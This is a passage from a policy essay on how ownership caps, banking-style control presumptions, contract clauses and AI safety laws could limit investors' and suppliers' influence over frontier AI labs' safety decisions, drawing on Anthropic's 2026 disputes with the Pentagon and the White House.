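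The investors were more active in private. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Jassy had discussed the dispute with Amodei, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had discussed possible solutions with Anthropic's executives and other investors. Some investors contacted people they knew in the administration. They told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

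Anthropic's main public support in those first days came from a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI. In a letter, the group expressed concern about the designation without naming Anthropic. OpenAI said it was trying to have the designation removed, although it had just signed its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified work.

Anthropic's investors disagreed about its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost money. Anthropic had about 270 investors, and it is hard for a group that size to press for one outcome.

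An ownership cap could not limit the department's influence, and a lower cap on Amazon's stake would probably not have made Jassy more helpful to Anthropic. Amazon sells cloud services to the government, including the service through which Anthropic handled classified work, and a smaller stake would have given Amazon less reason to risk those sales for Anthropic.

### Why the limits held

Anthropic lost its defence business but did not accept the "any lawful use" term. The simplest explanation is that it could afford to refuse. The contract was small, Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, and its projected annual revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks. The dispute also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and Anthropic had a record day for new users.

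Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. If they were right, staff opinion protected the limits in 2026, though it had defeated the board in 2023.

Anthropic's formal safeguards played little part in the dispute, which tested the chief executive's resolve rather than the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's directors were still a minority of the board when Amodei refused, and no investor is known to have tried to replace him.

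The dispute may also have been about more than the limits. Altman said that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If his description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had rejected from Anthropic, and personal hostility or the exact wording may explain the difference. But The Next Web reported that emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with him, showed a fight over the limits themselves. Both explanations could be true, since the Pentagon might have tolerated the same limits from a company it trusted more.

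### Amazon's call to the White House

A second dispute in 2026 involved an investor more directly. During a scheduled call with the White House on 11 June, Jassy raised a vulnerability that Amazon's researchers had identified. *Ett telefonsamtal från största investeraren utlöste Anthropics kris* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Fortune investigation, describes this call as the trigger for the government's action against Anthropic. Officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and use the models for cyberattacks. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, then lifted them in late June after working with Anthropic.

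Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in early September that Anthropic had settled its differences with the government. Michael replied the next day that the Pentagon's designation was still in effect.

If Colliander's account is right, an investor with only non-voting shares helped cause a restriction on a lab's models without asking the lab for anything. Jassy could have done the same with a stake of 1 percent, or none, because he needed only the information and someone in the White House to tell. His call may also have been good for safety. If the vulnerability was serious, officials needed to know about it, and a rule that stopped investors from reporting such problems would do more harm than good. But an investor, especially one that sells competing models, could also use such a call to hurt a lab.

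### What two cases can prove

Microsoft helped to reverse a board's decision without a vote, so limiting only votes is not enough to rule out such pressure. Such pressure does not always work, however, since Anthropic refused a powerful customer and kept growing.

The two disputes cannot show that caps are useless. Nobody tried to take over either lab by buying shares, the danger that caps address best. The 2025 restructuring also shows that a large ownership percentage can bring real power when a contract ties approval rights to it.

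It is also impossible to tell from these two disputes which safeguard matters most. Both outcomes matched what most of the staff appeared to want, and staff influence is a plausible explanation at companies that depend on a small number of researchers. But the cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of staff opinion. OpenAI's directors surprised their own managers and faced the collapse of the company within days. Anthropic's chief executive had been arguing with the Pentagon for months and risked a contract worth 1 percent of revenue. A useful comparison would need a lab whose staff and directors disagreed over a refusal that was costing it a large part of its sales.

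Disputes become public because somebody refuses a demand, so public disputes are also an unrepresentative sample that leaves out quiet concessions. Even after OpenAI's public crisis, Microsoft's texts about OpenAI's directors stayed private for more than two years, until Musk's lawsuit revealed them.

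## Writing limits that cover more than shares

Quiet concessions are hard to detect afterwards, so it is better to limit in advance what an outsider can use to force them. Legislatures can set these limits by law, labs can set them in their charters, and labs and investors can set them in their agreements.

### Four kinds of limit

A plain ownership cap is the easiest limit to apply. For example, a law could bar any cloud company from owning more than 10 percent of a frontier lab. But the cap wouldn't restrict a supplier that owns no shares, and the drafter would still have to specify which shares count.

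A cap with a control test, as in airline law, lets officials respond to vetoes, loans and supply contracts that the drafter did not foresee. This flexibility also creates uncertainty for investors.

Another option is to start a review whenever an investor receives a right on a set list, such as a board seat, as CFIUS does for sensitive businesses. This leaves passive investors alone and is fairly quick to apply, but it misses pressure that investors can exert without holding any rights.

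The most direct approach is to ban particular contract terms, such as an investor's veto over delaying a release. A lab can adopt such a ban without waiting for a legislature. However, the ban covers only the terms its drafters thought of, and a lab that badly needs money may agree to drop it.

A drafter can also combine these approaches, as the US Federal Reserve did for banks in 2020.

### The Federal Reserve's sliding scale

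US law is meant to keep banking separate from other business. A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, which the Federal Reserve supervises and largely restricts to financial activities. Most other companies that invest in banks therefore want to avoid controlling them.

The law sets two clear tests for control: holding 25 percent of any class of voting shares, or controlling the election of most of the directors. In 1970 Congress added a third, "controlling influence", because companies could arrange investments that fell just short of the first two. The Federal Reserve then judged influence case by case for decades. In *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the Federal Reserve conceded that investors often found the outcome hard to predict, and turned most of its past practice into published presumptions.

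The table summarises the main limits in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). An investor that exceeds any of them is presumed to control the company. The limits are cumulative, so a holder with 15 percent must also stay within the limits for 5 and 10 percent.

| Investor's share of the votes | Directors | Senior managers from the investor | Business with the investor | Contract rights |
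|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Less than a quarter of the board, and no power to block major decisions | One at most, and not the chief executive | Less than 10% of the bank's revenue and of its expenses | None that significantly restrict the bank's decisions |
| 10% or more | No more than a quarter of any committee that can bind the bank | Same | Less than 5%, on market terms | Same |
| 15% or more | Not the chair | None | Less than 2% | Same |
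| 25% or more | Control by law | Control by law | Control by law | Control by law |

The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor with one third or more of a bank's total equity controls the bank, even if none of the investor's shares can vote. It reasoned that a company listens to its largest shareholders because it may need more money from them and fears the signal a large sale would send. It set this threshold above 25 percent because non-voting equity gives less influence than votes.

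The rule also covers some common ways around it. It generally counts convertible notes as if the investor had already converted them into the largest possible number of shares. It can treat debt as equity if the debt works like equity, for example because it ranks behind other debts and falls due only after many years.

An investor can contest a finding of control and ask for a hearing. This is rare, according to the law firm Goodwin (2020), because investors treat the presumptions as fixed limits and consult the regulator's staff. In *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations*, Morrison Foerster expected the rule to replace most of the promises to stay passive that investors had negotiated one by one. The rule therefore keeps some of the certainty of a cap while covering much more than shares.

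Some investors and banks thought the limits were too strict and would discourage investment, especially in young technology companies. At least one suggested that a holder of 5 to 10 percent should be allowed to account for half of the other company's revenue or expenses. The Federal Reserve kept its percentages but made a useful concession by counting only business that was large for the company receiving the investment, instead of business that was large for either company. An investor can use a contract to interfere if the other company depends on that contract, whereas its own dependence only gives it a motive.

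### Pine at 14 percent

Suppose regulators applied the scale to Larch, an AI lab with annual revenue of $21 billion and expenses of $24 billion. Larch pays the cloud company Pine $9 billion a year for chips, and Pine now wants a 14 percent stake in Larch.

| What Pine holds | Result under the bank rule |
|---|---|
| 14% of the votes and the $9 billion contract | Presumed control, because the contract is 37.5% of Larch's expenses and the limit is 5% |
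| 14% of the votes, a $1 billion contract on market terms and a board observer | No presumption of control |
| The same, but with 15% of the votes | Presumed control, because the contract is 4.2% of expenses and the limit is now 2% |
| 14% of the votes, the $1 billion contract and a veto over delaying a release | Presumed control, because of the veto |
| 14% of the equity in permanently non-voting shares, the $9 billion contract and the veto | Probably no presumption of control |
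| The same, plus notes that would raise Pine's share of the equity to 35% | Presumed control, because Pine passes one third |

The third row shows why the scale is better than a single cap. Pine's extra 1 percent of the votes matters because Pine is also a supplier, while a pension fund that sold nothing to Larch could buy the same shares freely.

The second row is not certain, because the Federal Reserve reserved the right to act on a business relationship below the limits if it is hard to replace and necessary for core functions. A $1 billion contract for chips that Larch could not get elsewhere might qualify.

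The fifth row shows the rule's main weakness for AI labs. Pine can have a veto over Larch's most important safety decision and supply most of its chips, because the rule normally counts vetoes and business ties only if the investor has at least 5 percent of the votes. The regulator chose this condition because ordinary loans and service contracts often restrict what a company may do. Contracts that let an investor direct the company's core business are an exception, but one veto might not be enough to qualify.

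A law for AI labs should count a veto over safety decisions as outside influence, whatever the size of the holder's stake. This would catch few ordinary loans, because a bank that wants its money back rarely needs a say in when a model is released. The law should also measure supply contracts by both their cost and the time the lab would need to replace the compute.

A cap on "voting shares" also needs to say whether it covers non-voting shares that can gain votes, because the same investor could otherwise be counted as holding either zero or about 27 percent. Amazon has no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but its Class N shares generally gain votes when Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The Federal Reserve treats such shares as non-voting only if the holder is limited to certain kinds of sale, such as a wide public sale or sales that give no buyer 2 percent of the votes. Anthropic's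 shares would probably fail this condition. If a regulator counted Amazon's Class N shares as voting shares, treated Amazon's notes as converted and left out everyone else's Class N shares, Amazon would have at least 26.8 percent of Class A, above the 25 percent line.

The rule is also lenient about information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* (2023) does not count a board observer as a director or treat regular consultation or notice of important events as a restriction on the company. That is reasonable for a test of control, but a lab that wants to limit influence has to address these rights separately.

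### Clauses for a lab's agreements

A lab can write stronger terms into its own contracts. The drafts below are for Larch and Pine, and a lawyer would need to define their terms and fit them to local law. The first draft removes vetoes.

> Larch may, without Pine's consent, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, pause training, tighten its safety framework, refuse a use or report an incident. This clause overrides every other agreement between Larch and Pine.

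The second sentence matters because a veto can be indirect. Without it, Pine might block a delay by refusing to approve the budget for it. The Code of Federal Regulations has a useful checklist of rights that may restrict a company, including influence over its spending, senior appointments, choice of auditor and financial targets. The draft protects only cautious decisions, so Larch could still let someone veto changes that would weaken its safety framework.

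The second clause deals with the financial penalties for a pause.

> A safety pause does not put Larch in default, raise its interest rate or let Pine withhold promised money. Revenue and capacity targets exclude the months of the pause, up to six months in any two years. Larch's independent directors must approve the pause and give their reasons in writing.

Suppose Pine's financing requires annual revenue of $20 billion, and a four-month pause would cut Larch's revenue from $21 billion to $19 billion. Larch would miss the target under an ordinary contract. With this clause, it would need $13.3 billion in the other eight months and would earn $14 billion.

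Investors have good reason to resist this clause, since a lab with disappointing sales could claim to be pausing for safety. The time limit, the directors' approval and the minimum payments Larch would still owe reduce that risk. Even so, Pine would probably ask for a higher interest rate or more shares in return.

The third clause gives the lab time to replace a supplier.

> Pine must give Larch twelve months' notice before withdrawing compute. Larch may cancel on three months' notice. If Pine believes that Larch has misused the compute, an arbitrator decides whether Pine may withdraw sooner.

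The arbitrator is meant for conditions like the one Musk announced for Anthropic, under which the supplier would decide whether an AI had harmed humanity. The longer notice would cost Larch money. In the earlier example, Larch paid its second supplier, Spruce, $400 million a month and stood to lose about $3.2 billion in revenue if Spruce left on 90 days' notice. If Spruce charged 10 percent more for longer notice, Larch would pay an extra $480 million a year. Counting only lost revenue, that is worth paying if the chance of Spruce leaving in a given year is above 15 percent. It may be worth paying even if the chance is lower, because Spruce could use the threat of leaving many times without carrying it out.

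The fourth clause keeps an investor from lifting its own cap.

> Only Larch may waive the limit on Pine's stake, and only if a majority of the directors chosen by its trustees agree. Larch must publish the waiver within two working days.

Amazon and Google can waive their own limits at Anthropic. Giving the lab's managers the power to waive them instead would be only a small improvement, because they are likely to use it when money runs short. Requiring the consent of directors chosen by people with no financial stake would make the cap harder to trade away, though it could slow an urgent rescue.

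The last clause is about hidden agreements.

Pine and Larch have listed all their agreements in a schedule, including side letters. Neither may enforce an agreement that is missing from it. Larch must give the schedule to its trustees and publish every right that concerns a safety decision.

The British competition authority learned of Google's consultation rights at Anthropic only while investigating Amazon, so voluntary disclosure is not enough. Companies can reasonably keep prices secret, but that doesn't justify hiding a veto. If a revenue target is too sensitive to publish, the trustees could at least learn how close the lab is to missing it.

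### Getting investors to keep their promises

If Pine breaks one of these promises, Larch may have to sue the company that supplies most of its chips. Larch's managers may decide giving in is easier, so the agreement could let the trustees sue on Larch's behalf. The clause against vetoes is easier to enforce than the others, because Larch can go ahead with its decision and leave Pine to sue.

CFIUS has the best public record of a government enforcing similar promises. When it clears a deal with conditions, the parties usually sign a mitigation agreement, which may restrict access to data or require independent directors. CFIUS's enforcement page lists nine penalties between 2018 and 2024, totaling about $91 million, with seven of them in 2023 and 2024.

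T-Mobile's $60 million penalty makes up two thirds of that total. The company had signed an agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint, which left it with large foreign shareholders. Between August 2020 and June 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly. Hunton's *CFIUS Fines T-Mobile $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access and Breach Response* noted that T-Mobile was the only penalised company the committee had named.

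The penalty came about three years after the violations, far too late for a dispute over a four-month delay. It would also be a small deterrent in the AI industry. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for compute, so the $60 million penalty equals about 14 hours of those payments.

A less famous case from 2024 is more relevant to safety governance. A company's majority shareholders had all its independent directors removed, which left the company without a security director and the board's security committee unable to work. The company paid $8.5 million. A lab that promises to keep a safety committee should therefore specify what happens if the seats are empty. For example, it could bar new model releases until the committee has enough members to meet, which would give managers a reason to fill vacancies quickly.

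Besides imposing fines, the committee can reopen a deal it had cleared, ask a court for an order or negotiate a plan to repair the damage. In another 2024 case, the parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary. The foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in that subsidiary, and the penalty was $18 million. An investor in a lab would probably fear losing a valuable stake more than paying a fine.

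But the committee does not always go that far. It has closed some cases with only a letter, even when one party broke an order by transferring assets to a company controlled by certain foreign persons. It fined two other parties just $100,000 and $200,000 for missing deadlines to sell. The committee would normally have no power to enforce an American cloud company's promises to a lab, so the lab would need another enforcer, such as the state attorneys general who hold OpenAI to its restructuring promises.

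### Duties that bind any owner

A government can also regulate safety decisions directly, without restricting ownership. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons.

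New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported.

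These duties help most when an investor wants an incident kept quiet. If Pine asked Larch to hide one until after a share sale, Larch could answer that doing so would be illegal. A deadline also lets managers refuse without accusing a valuable partner of bad intentions.

The laws are weaker on releases and changes to the framework. Under SB 53 the lab writes its own framework, so an investor can press for a lax one. The lab must publish changes to the framework, which makes them harder to make quietly but does not forbid them. These laws also leave labs largely free to decide which customers to refuse and whom to appoint to the board, so charters and contracts still have to cover those decisions.

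The size of the penalties matters too. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million, which is less than Anthropic's average sales every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's sales rate in that quarter, roughly $67 billion a year, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

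Congress has considered similar duties. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a 2026 bill that would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access for testing. A developer that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the agency's guidance, a minimum that is also tiny compared with a large lab's daily sales.

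### Proposals to exclude some owners

The most developed proposals of 2025 and 2026 would ban some kinds of investor in AI developers altogether, in effect a cap of zero, rather than set a percentage cap on investors.

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a policy blueprint from Vanderbilt University, proposes that companies selling basic cloud services should not also own AI models. It would forbid the separated companies from sharing staff or directors. Precedents for this kind of separation include a 1906 law that separated railways from coal mines. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* adds the option of barring chip designers, including Nvidia, from investing in AI developers.

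The Vanderbilt blueprint also proposes neutrality rules, under which a cloud company would have to treat similar customers alike. These rules address dependence on compute better than a ban on ownership, because a cloud company with no shares in a lab could still make the lab wait longer for chips. A neutrality rule would make that illegal if the company served similar customers first. Enforcing the rule would take some work, since two labs with different contracts may not count as similar customers.

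The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill proposed by US Senator Bernie Sanders, goes further. It would forbid any entity with a business outside AI from holding a large AI company. It has no exception for small stakes, so a literal reading could exclude ordinary investment firms as well as Amazon. Existing companies would have 90 days to comply, so Amazon would have to dispose of its whole stake in Anthropic in that time.

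The same bill would stop AI companies from sharing directors with companies outside AI. This could harm labs' existing safety structures. Vas Narasimhan, one of the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust, runs the drug company Novartis and would have to give up one of the two posts. OpenAI and its Foundation would probably have to stop sharing directors as well, which some critics of OpenAI would welcome.

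The bill would then give a public fund half of every class of each company's shares. At Anthropic, the fund could receive half of the trust's Class T and half of the founders' Class F. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. That might protect a cautious release decision from investors, but it would make a government body the most powerful outsider at every large lab. The president would appoint the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists and could remove them only for cause.

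Sam Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership in principle but not the 50 percent stake, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

### Capital, delay and official discretion

Banning suppliers from owning shares would hurt a young lab more than a mature one. Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering, about a quarter of the money it raised that week. Other investors might have supplied much of that money, though perhaps at a lower share price. In 2019, by contrast, Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's outside money. A strict rule could therefore protect large labs by making it harder for new ones to start.

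A sliding scale would block less investment, because a supplier could still invest if it kept either its votes or its business with the lab small. Some companies would have to choose between selling chips to a lab and voting on its directors. Many would choose to sell chips and take non-voting shares, as Amazon and Google have done, so the scale would mainly affect votes and vetoes rather than the amount of capital.

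Delay is a more serious problem. A lab that had to wait as long for money as Virgin America did for its licence could run out of cash or fall behind its competitors. Published presumptions reduce delay because most investors can use them to check their own deals. The law could also give the regulator, say, 60 days to decide the remaining cases, and let it impose conditions later if it discovered an undisclosed agreement.

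Official discretion is especially dangerous for AI labs because the government is also a customer. After a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, officials could use a control review to punish the lab. An agency that does not buy the lab's models should therefore make the decision, and it should have to give reasons that a court can review.

Contract clauses avoid this danger because no official has to approve them, but the lab has to persuade its investors to accept them. Because of the hold-up problem, the lab is most likely to succeed while several suppliers are still competing for its business.
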